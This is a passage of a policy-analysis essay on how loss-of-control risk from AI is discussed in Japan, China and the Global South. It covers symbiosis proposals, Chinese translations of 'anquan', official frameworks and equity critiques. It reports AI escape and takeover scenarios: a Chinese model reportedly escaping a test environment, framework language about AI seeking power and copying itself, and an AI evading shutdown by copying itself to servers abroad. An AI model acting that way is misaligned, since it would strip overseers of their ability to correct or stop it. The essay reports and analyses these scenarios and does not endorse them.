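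Some of Yamakawa's other work goes much further. *Life revolution scenario*, by Yamakawa and Matsuo, proposes that control of technology pass to a society of digital life forms, because such a society could last longer. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a planned transition from human-led to shared and finally to AI-led governance. Planning to hand over control, unlike preparing for its loss, is incompatible with trying to keep it. Zeng also speaks of a "symbiotic society", but would leave the final decision to people.

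Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, proposes a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" that advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. If that is wrong, symbiosis looks much less attainable. A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), a Japanese-led statement open for signature, objected that living with a superintelligence as equals would require solving alignment or control first. Another reader replied that coexistence need not be equal, and that the work could help if AI turned out to be only partly aligned. This answers part of the objection, but a superintelligence indifferent to people would still have little reason to accept any arrangement they offered.

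### What the writers drew on

Foreign warnings had reached Chinese readers before most of these texts appeared. *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* (2014) ("Where is robot 'evolution' stuck?"), a June article in Science and Technology Daily, reported Stephen Hawking's remark that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. In February 2015 a translated American essay on superintelligence began to spread on WeChat, so widely that Wang (2015) wrote a rebuttal, *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"). MIRI's website also has an undated Chinese translation, *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, of Yudkowsky's (2006) essay on AI as a global risk. A text's availability does not prove that a particular person read it, so references and borrowed concepts are better evidence.

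| Text | What it draws on | Likely origin of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2015 | Trends in brain science and computing; a quotation from Alan Turing | Uncertain |
| Zhao Tingyang, 2018 | Zhao's own theory of *tianxia*; a critique of Marx | Probably local reworking |
| Gao, Huang and others, 2021 | Categories of risk similar to earlier Western ones | Probably local reworking |
| Zhang, 2022 | Faults already visible in neural networks | Closest to independent |
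| Yamakawa, 2024 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell and Tegmark, among others | Local reworking |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Bostrom; OpenAI; the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming | Local reworking |

Zeng's case is the clearest. The 2025 paper quotes Bostrom's comparison between humanity's future and the fate of gorillas, which now depends on people. Zeng then draws on Wang's teaching on good and evil to argue that an untrained AI contains neither, and that training on human data adds both. Human feedback is meant to help AI tell them apart, but Zeng thinks AI cannot do this without real understanding. The idea of the danger thus comes from Bostrom at Oxford, while much of the diagnosis and the remedy comes from Chinese philosophy, a combination one would expect from Acharya's account of localisation.

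Yamakawa cites Bostrom and the American researcher Steve Omohundro for the second assumption, the instrumental convergence thesis. Koichi Takahashi, who also belongs to the brain initiative, presented an earlier paper in Japan in 2018. Its English version, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023), cites Bostrom, but it also cites a work from 2019, so Takahashi must have updated the references and may have added Bostrom later.

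The case for independent origins is strongest for Zhang, because the argument starts from problems that any engineer could observe. But researchers everywhere were studying those problems, and Zhang had spent two years at the University of Illinois. The case is also weaker for Zhang's warnings about superintelligence than for the point about today's networks.

The concern seems to have a domestic audience. Most of the remarks that Logogram collected were in Chinese, and many came from talks to Chinese listeners that weren't promoted abroad, so the speakers probably weren't mainly trying to impress foreigners. But this doesn't show that they would have raised the subject without foreign texts. By 2025 the Chinese discussion openly included foreign proposals. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) begins a list of possible responses with Bengio's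 "scientist AI" and superalignment.

### Does culture explain the difference?

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song argues that aspects of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts. If that is right, these traditions are an unlikely source of the fear of catastrophe. They may still have influenced what people proposed to do about it.

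Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, which has its main base in Los Angeles and did a good deal to apply this philosophy to AI. *Context and Inquiry* describes dialogues that began in late 2017. The organisers asked participants how technology was changing humans, nature and machines, what ethics should govern relations with machines, which values AI should learn, and what this meant for Chinese philosophy. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists Zhao Tingyang and Zeng among the 17 contributors to the resulting book. These questions would naturally lead philosophers to emphasise their own traditions, but none was about extinction, so they do not explain why Zhao and Zeng took up that danger.

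In Japan, advocates of symbiosis point to religion and popular fiction. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* cites a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. Shoka Kadoi, a Japanese participant in an online discussion, mentioned science-fiction animation and a background of animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things and objects. Neither offers data to support these claims about Japanese culture.

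There is some support for local roots in Japan. Yamakawa expected Japanese culture to influence the programme and warned that this might bias it. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a talk from Tokyo's field-building period, Takahashi (2024) extended alignment from individual systems to a "harmonious society" of people and machines. But Takahashi also said that long-term risks had received relatively little attention in Japan, which would be surprising if the culture readily produced the worry. And in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) called their field independent of ideology, a year before the manifesto presented symbiosis as distinctively Japanese.

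Zeng reached a similar ideal through Confucian philosophy, which is another reason for doubt. A simpler explanation is that Zeng and Yamakawa both doubt that people can control a superintelligence by imposing rules on it. Anyone who shares that doubt must either try to prevent a superintelligence from being built or look for a way to live with it. Culture would be a stronger explanation if Japanese researchers who think control is achievable also preferred symbiosis.

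## The view that the Chinese state took up the words for its own purposes

Huang, Zhang and Zeng spoke as researchers, so even if they were sincere, their statements don't show what the Chinese government means when it uses the same words. "Human control", "loss of control" and "AI safety" have become common in official language since 2021, and sceptics think the Party already had its own uses for them. On this view, Western readers who hoped to find a partner mistook a long-standing programme of political control for fear of AI.

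### One word, two translations

The sceptics' case starts with the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety or security. A Chinese writer doesn't have to specify which, but an English translator usually does, and the choice can change what the sentence seems to be about.

The best-known example comes from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of top Party leaders that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Its decision includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The Party's official English version is a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and Sheehan offers a more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Both translate *anquan* (安全) as "safety", but the word can also mean "security". "Safety" suggests inspectors who check whether a model is dangerous, while "security" suggests officials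 who guard the country against hackers, foreign software and hostile propaganda.

The clause just before it calls for a stronger system of *wangluo anquan*, which the official translators rendered as "cybersecurity". So they translated *anquan* as "security" and then, a few characters later, as "safety". The grammar doesn't show which is right for AI, so the evidence has to come from the surrounding text and from what officials do in the name of *anquan*.

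### What the content standard tests

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined what China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires of AI developers. The regulator had released new AI safety standards that March, to take effect on 1 November. They list 31 "main safety and security risks". Each developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions to check that its model gives acceptable answers. The bank must cover every language and type of content that the developer's service offers, and the developer must update it at least once a month.

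The standard's list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity or endangering national security, although some of the other risks match international practice. Colville also found sample questions that were marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly produced by a body that helped to draft it. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

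Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave only stock statements about the government's good work, while the third named some programmes and added similar praise. One question to three chatbots is a small test, and the standard is much better evidence. A company must file its model with the regulator and meet the standards before it can launch. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standards, so Colville concludes that the pledge probably put political security first too.

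That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Rules for public chatbots naturally concentrate on what chatbots tell people, so they don't show that officials ignore other dangers. But the rules do raise a harder question for anyone who thinks Beijing fears catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China adopt frontier safety policies, under which developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan safeguards in advance. One of its authors pointed out in a post about the paper that Chinese regulators already have the authority and capacity to require this, since they enforce far heavier rules on content. If they can make companies check for 31 kinds of risk, they can also make them check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. As of late 2025 regulators had not required such checks, and a lack of power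 can't explain why.

### Control against speed

Lee (2026), who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the two countries are having different debates. Americans weigh safety against speed, asking how fast models should improve given how well developers can test and secure them. In China the main tension is between control and speed. The Party wants people and companies to adopt AI quickly, but fears that widespread use will weaken its command over information, data and social order. A government plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

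Lee finds both sides of this tension in the bureaucracy, with the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator on the side of control, and the economic planning agency and the industry ministry on the side of speed. The people most concerned with frontier risk, at the science ministry and places such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, appear to have much less authority than either side. Lee admits the division is rough, since the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content.

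Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen named six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. They did not include slowing down, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the same time. Caixin's (2026) summary in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* ("State Security Minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance") presents the whole subject as part of the five-year plan's reforms to national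 security.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chen also described American models as a danger to China's critical infrastructure, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A month earlier, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. An official who feared AI itself would have had reason to worry about Chinese models as well as American ones.

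The essay clearly shows how China's security service thinks, but it is weaker evidence about the leadership as a whole, because a minister of state security is likely to put political security first on almost any subject.

A government with this much power over its networks may also feel that it has less to fear. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. That would work only if officials noticed in time and the AI was running on machines they could reach. It would fail if the AI had already copied itself to servers abroad.

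### Whose control?

Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay under "human control", and Lee asks whose control that is. The answer depends partly on the text, because the phrase appeared in an ethics document, then in a diplomatic one, and then in a speech by the head of the Party.

The Party called for AI to be controllable before it spoke of human control. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review of China's cybersecurity work in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine attached to the internet regulator. In the same sentence he spoke of protecting the people's interests and national security. Sheehan thinks the phrase then referred to China's own command of the technology, not to machines that might resist correction.

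In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry issued six ethical norms, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Here "control" means people controlling AI, which is close to what safety researchers mean by it. This reading fits at least one of the people responsible, Xue Lan, who chaired the committee and later co-wrote the warning about extreme risks. But the norms were soft law from a single ministry.

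In October 2023, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeats the phrase almost exactly. The wording now had the leadership's approval, but it had a different audience, since the initiative sets out principles for other governments and supports an international AI body within the United Nations. "Human" could therefore mean humanity, with states acting on its behalf. In July of that year, in a speech that MIRI quotes, China's ambassador had told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The remark is about machines, but it does not specify who would press the button.

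At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Governments do all of these things, so in practice the human control he described is state control, even though the danger includes a machine that nobody controls.

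Specialists disagree about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is narrower, and Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which Xi used it about AI specifically. His January 2026 warning to the Politburo about technology out of control concerned new technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks, which could mean faults in a model's design, from "secondary" ones, which could mean harm that follows from its use. Even so, Arcesati doubts that the leaders are worried about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech took human control to include preserving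 human judgment in an age of AI, which is as much a worry about people depending on AI as about AI escaping their control.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thinks Xi's emphasis was new, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Lu also suggests a motive that fits the sceptics' view. Chinese models are now close to the best American ones, and showing that it shares other people's concerns helps China to lead and to sell abroad.

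MIRI, which wants a halt to AI development and is keen to find allies in Beijing, became more careful about how it described Xi's speech. In its July memo, it introduced his words as a warning that AI could escape human control. In its October update, it kept the quotation but removed that description.

Some readers in China did take Xi to be asking about humanity and machines, since he had opened with the question of how people should get along with machines that think. In August a Party journal printed an answer by Tang Shiqi, head of Peking University's school of international studies. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of the age on AI development"), Tang (2026) wrote that people obviously cannot choose to submit to the rule of AI, then asked whether they could avoid giving up their dominant place in the world to something cleverer than themselves. Tang was writing about control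 by the human species, and the state has little role in his argument.

In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by an agent, and the listed dangers include "operational loss of control". The guidelines place control with the user, who should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own.

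### Beside earthquakes and epidemics

Where ambiguous words appear in a document may help clarify their meaning. The Third Plenum decision's clause on AI is in a long section on national security, within a part on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological hazards. The decision deals with AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes with some confidence that the clause refers to large threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, and has nothing to do with censorship. An expert on Chinese AI policy told the China Media Project that the clause was the first direct reference at this level to AI safety as a matter of public safety.

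This is the best single reply to Colville, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Politburo had already listed "AI *anquan*" with biosecurity, cybersecurity and data security when it reviewed a national security strategy in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. AI's place beside biological threats in the 2024 decision may therefore owe something to that older list. Second, the 2026 review in *China Cyberspace*, the regulator's own magazine, includes the plenum clause among the Party's new tasks in cybersecurity, which is the regulator's area of work, whatever the drafters meant by the clause.

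Official commentary in 2024 did not settle the matter. An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, was much closer to the foreign debate, calling for research on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 continued the comparison with disasters by putting AI *anquan* incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. The co-author's post on emergency measures takes this as a sign that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. That is possible, but a government can list an event because it would need a national response, without expecting it soon. An "AI *anquan* incident" could also be a power cut or a wave of faked videos. Emergency planning in China has four phases (prevention,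 warning, response and recovery), and the law requires officials to prepare for emergencies as well as react to them. Prevention and warning are the phases that would have to stop a catastrophe, and according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the concrete arrangements for them were still under development in late 2025.

### Three versions of a framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains much more specific language. A standards committee wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator, which also issued the list of 31 risks.

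| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | The drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence; a new principle calls for "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
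| 3.0, September 2026 | Loss of control and biological risks both appear; new safety baselines cover agents that act on their own, with checks on a model's "value alignment" and monitoring after launch |

The first two rows follow The Straits Times. The last row draws on Lee and on Sun's (2026) newspaper commentary *筑牢国家网络安全屏障* ("Building a strong national cybersecurity barrier"), about the week when the regulator released version 3.0.

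The scenario in version 1.0 involves an AI that gathers resources and seeks power, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It cannot be read as a rule about forbidden content, however *anquan* is translated. The drafters added self-awareness, as Huang, Zhang Bo and Zeng had done, so they may have drawn on Chinese researchers as well as foreign texts. After version 2.0, the regulator's website carried an expert's explanation that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including a case of "AI breaking loose".

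The framework thus refutes the strongest form of scepticism, that *anquan* is only a polite name for censorship. A more modest scepticism is still possible. Sun describes version 3.0 as practical guidance for the industry, whereas a company that fails the content standard can't launch its model. "Value alignment" is also ambiguous, because the values in question might be core socialist ones. The regulator has written about loss of control three times, each time in a document with less force than its rules on speech.

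### The *Qiushi* essay

The bluntest official warning so far came in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan, states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even create "a major *anquan* risk that threatens human survival". The reference to human survival shows that *anquan* here does not mean the control of forbidden content.

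According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post records some doubts. Some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve a system that keeps improving itself. The words about diverging goals and human survival are alarming under either translation.

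The rest of the essay gives the sceptics more support. The warning is a single sentence after a list of other cross-border dangers, including deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing asks for safety red lines and for AI to remain under human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment, and does not call for slower development. Qing criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and proposes that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is an unlikely starting point for a writer who put the survival of humanity first, unless the writer thought that the great powers distrusted each other too much for anything harder.

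Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website published the essay's part on challenges as a separate article. It kept the sentence about human survival, so the editors were evidently comfortable with the wording. But the article doesn't count as a second source, because it came from the same journal. A similar sentence in a State Council regulation or a Politburo readout would be much stronger evidence.

### Budgets, tests and enforcement

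The texts rule out the idea that Chinese officials talk about AI *anquan* only to justify censorship. They also give little support to the hope that Beijing shares the founding network's priorities, because none contains a request for developers to stop or wait. They fit best with the view that officials have added loss of control to the dangers the state must manage, while still putting political stability first. This is compatible with a wish for standing abroad, since a government can believe a warning and also benefit from repeating it. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argues that the debate is quiet because of control rather than consent, so the lack of open dissent is weak evidence of what people in China think.

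More speeches will add little evidence on this question, but spending could add more. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's words lead to faster technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. The China AI Safety and Development Association would be an obvious place to look for new funding, since it appeared to have no budget of its own in mid-2025.

Mandatory tests would be stronger evidence. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and to stricter limits on what companies may publish. A bank of 2,000 questions about biological weapons and self-copying, updated monthly like the political one, would show that the regulator had given the two dangers similar weight.

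Enforcement is the hardest evidence to fake, and the published enforcement figures so far concern content. Sun reports that in a campaign against the misuse of AI for false information and impersonation, officials removed over 5.61 million items, acted against more than 49,000 accounts and penalised over 2,400 websites and apps. The sceptics' view would be hard to maintain if regulators also held back a leading Chinese model because it had failed a test for dangerous abilities. China may soon have a chance to write the power to do this into law. A senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

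## The view that the agenda serves rich countries

Chinese officials could fit loss of control into a list of dangers that they had already drawn up. Governments without frontier AI companies have had less say over which dangers get international attention, and critics think the result suits the countries that build the models. Their argument has four steps, although few critics make all of them:

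1. The countries and companies that build the most capable models also decide which risks count.
2. Attention, money and expertise are limited.
3. Work on extreme future harm therefore takes the place of work on harms that people in poorer countries already suffer.
4. Rules that follow from this choice protect the companies and countries already in the lead.

There is good evidence that those who build AI set the agenda. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, introduced commentaries on "Global Majority" views of AI safety from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Okolo notes that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences, and that standard tests of language models rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) point out in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that Open Philanthropy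 similarly sought specialists in American, British, EU and Chinese policy when it advertised jobs in AI governance in 2023.

Delegates raised the issue at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that a Pakistani delegate objected to a small group of countries and companies writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

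### Model risks and deployment risks

Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers, act on its own or help with a biological or cyber attack. Deployment risks come from the institutions and people around a system once it is in use. They include discrimination, surveillance, failures in particular languages, and decisions that nobody can challenge.

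A model can pass every frontier safety test in London and still do harm in Nairobi. A United Nations scientific panel told the Geneva meeting that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Testers will miss an error like this if they never test the language it occurs in.

The same rule can also have different effects in different places. If a company must publish a report on its model, the report is useful where journalists, courts and data protection authorities can act on it, but may change nothing where these institutions are weak.

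Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, so the distinction is a reason to test more, not to ignore those models. Many dangers also belong to both categories. At a Brookings webinar, transcribed as *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described criminal networks in Myanmar and Cambodia whose scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people. Frontier AI could help them clone voices and automate fraud, and the damage would depend on both the model's abilities and who is ready to use them. Kraprayoon wanted evaluators to draw on regional experts and companies to make safeguards work in less widely used languages.

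Other speakers disagreed about what safety means. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori student at the University of New South Wales, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" and said it ignored rising seas and data centres' use of water and power. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety, defined the field as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation doubted that Spanish had a perfect translation for "AI safety".

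Speakers at the same meeting can also raise concerns about both extreme harm and justice. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a webinar at which the institute's Scott Timcke said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". Another speaker, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, had prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances, with results that the institute calls shocking. "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough," Akogo said, and Timcke agreed that nobody should neglect the problem.

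### What counts as "existential"

Orembo describes some deployment risks as "existential especially because of the nature of their slow violence". The examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. *Whose Safety?* similarly argues that anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic, and that what counts as a catastrophe depends on whose well-being is taken to represent humanity's.

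The wider meaning of "existential" makes it harder to dismiss a harm just because it affects only some people. A family that loses its welfare payments may go hungry, whatever happens to the rest of humanity. Calling such harms existential is also a way to claim for them some of the urgency that the word already carries.

The wider sense is less precise than the standard one, which covers only events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Because the wider sense can include both an unfair credit score and an engineered pandemic, the label no longer helps a government decide which to tackle first. It also hides the practical difference between reversible harms, such as a lost welfare payment that a court can restore, and extinction, which is permanent.

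*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both sides of the debate often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and cites an article by Bengio as one example.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a more exact way to count slow harms. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions interact over time and weaken institutions, markets and trust. Eventually an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

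This definition would include unfair credit scoring only if it contributed to such a collapse. Someone would have to show that the harms reinforce one another, that societies fail to repair the damage and that the collapse is permanent. Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage is enough, leaving that to other work. Most of Orembo's examples would probably not qualify, but they would still be unjust, and governments would have good reason to fix them.

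A broad definition of safety may not suit the critics either. At a University of Cape Town webinar, Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when it becomes part of safety. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) warns that people may then begin to treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice.

### The contest to define the risk

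Orembo and Okolo write mainly about countries that import AI. In China, which builds frontier models, the argument is about rivalry between builders. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong (2025) asks why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, governments sign declarations about it and then go back to competing. Dong answers that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition".

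Nobody can yet prove which AI danger is greatest, so each player can promote the one that suits it. With nuclear weapons, people could measure blast and radiation and then design rules. According to Dong, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI builds on the EU's experience with data protection. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Companies choose safety tests that favour their own methods.

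Dong includes China among the players, so the essay is more than a complaint about the West. But a government's interest in promoting a risk doesn't show whether the risk is real, and Dong accepts that technical safeguards are essential however people define the danger. Dong's national categories are also too neat. Chinese and Western scientists jointly used the phrase "global public good" in their Venice statement on catastrophic risk, and *Qiushi* has since warned of a threat to human survival, a theme Dong treats as American.

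Dong would let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another instead of seeking a single global agreement. That could work for deepfakes or credit scoring, because countries can copy each other's successes and avoid each other's mistakes. It is much less suitable for loss of control, where one country's mistake could harm all the others.

### Why poorer countries may have more to fear

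Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, share Orembo's concern about weak institutions but reach a different conclusion. They argue that such institutions, together with recurring armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour, make advanced AI especially dangerous for poorer countries. They mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected these within five to ten years, which now looks cautious. They list six dangers:

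- Lost income. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. Foreign companies could automate call-centre and computing work, and later factory work, and bring it home.
- Deadlier wars. Foreign powers already stand accused of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and could supply autonomous weapons in the same way. AI could also help fighters to make new biological weapons.
- Lasting dictatorship. AI agents could track and threaten dissidents indefinitely, and AI weapons would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order. Many countries lack courts that could stop this.
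- Manipulation. Surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil and India than in richer countries, so people there may be easier to mislead.
- Cultural subordination. Models absorb mostly Western values from their data and from the people who rate their answers, and retraining on local data may not remove them.
- Mass death, possibly extinction, if developers fail to solve alignment.

Only the last danger depends on the standard argument about loss of control. A government unconvinced by that argument still has five reasons to pay attention to frontier AI, and it can accept them without agreeing that preventing extinction should be the top priority.

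Abungu and colleagues also explain why national rules would offer limited protection. People can get around a ban on an online model with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and the computers that run the model may be abroad. They therefore urge governments to act while companies are still developing the systems, by appointing expert groups and forming coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western states.

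A coalition needs something to bargain with. In their 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues made four claims about where poorer countries might find leverage:

1. Computing sites. India's national programme had deployed 18 supercomputers, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of data centres there. Host countries could set conditions on training.
2. Human feedback. Developers use people's ratings to train models, and some of that work takes place in the Global South, where governments could regulate it.
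3. Open models. Developers in these countries could retrain a freely released model into a more dangerous one, so local rules matter.
4. International rules. Developing countries have influenced negotiations before, by arguing that a low-carbon transition would slow their growth and that public health matters more than patents on medicines.

Data centres and rating work give countries less power than they seem to, because companies can move both elsewhere or replace some human ratings with AI feedback. The 2023 paper also expects governments to offer large incentives to attract data centres, which would make it hard to impose costly conditions. Influence over international rules is harder to take away, but countries might not use it for safety if they decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, a scenario the paper considers.

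Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which belongs to the founding network, so the reply may reflect the network's influence rather than independent African concern. That possibility matters for the history of the idea, but it doesn't make the six dangers less plausible.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the displacement claim on individuals. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

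Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This gave the displacement claim some support, though the fall was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. They did not fall in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

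*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results provide little evidence about institutions. Although a reader can worry about two things at once, a ministry with three AI specialists must decide what they work on.

The evidence from governments doesn't show extreme risk displacing other subjects either, since their documents barely mention it. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by AI committees in American states and found that 44% discussed misinformation and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African governments also concentrate on near-term risks.

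Research gives the critics more support. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew. But at the machine learning and language conferences, where most of the technical work appears, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

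However, few of the new safety papers were mainly about catastrophe. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt primarily with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Fear of catastrophe may still have motivated much of that work, but abstracts often leave out researchers' motives. The count better supports the complaint that safety research has a narrow view of harm, since none of the abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities.

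Displacement of other issues is more plausible in international bodies, which have short agendas and few staff. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that global governance may overlook social and economic harms as powerful states concentrate on technical safety. Testing this would require knowing how the same staff and money would otherwise have been used. Britain would probably not have spent its safety institute's budget on welfare appeals in Kenya, but a United Nations meeting that spends an afternoon on deceptive models has less time for other subjects.

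### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of catastrophe helps leading AI companies. They point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the question. Still, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models in 2024, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies, and this counts against the view that such rules favour the leading companies.

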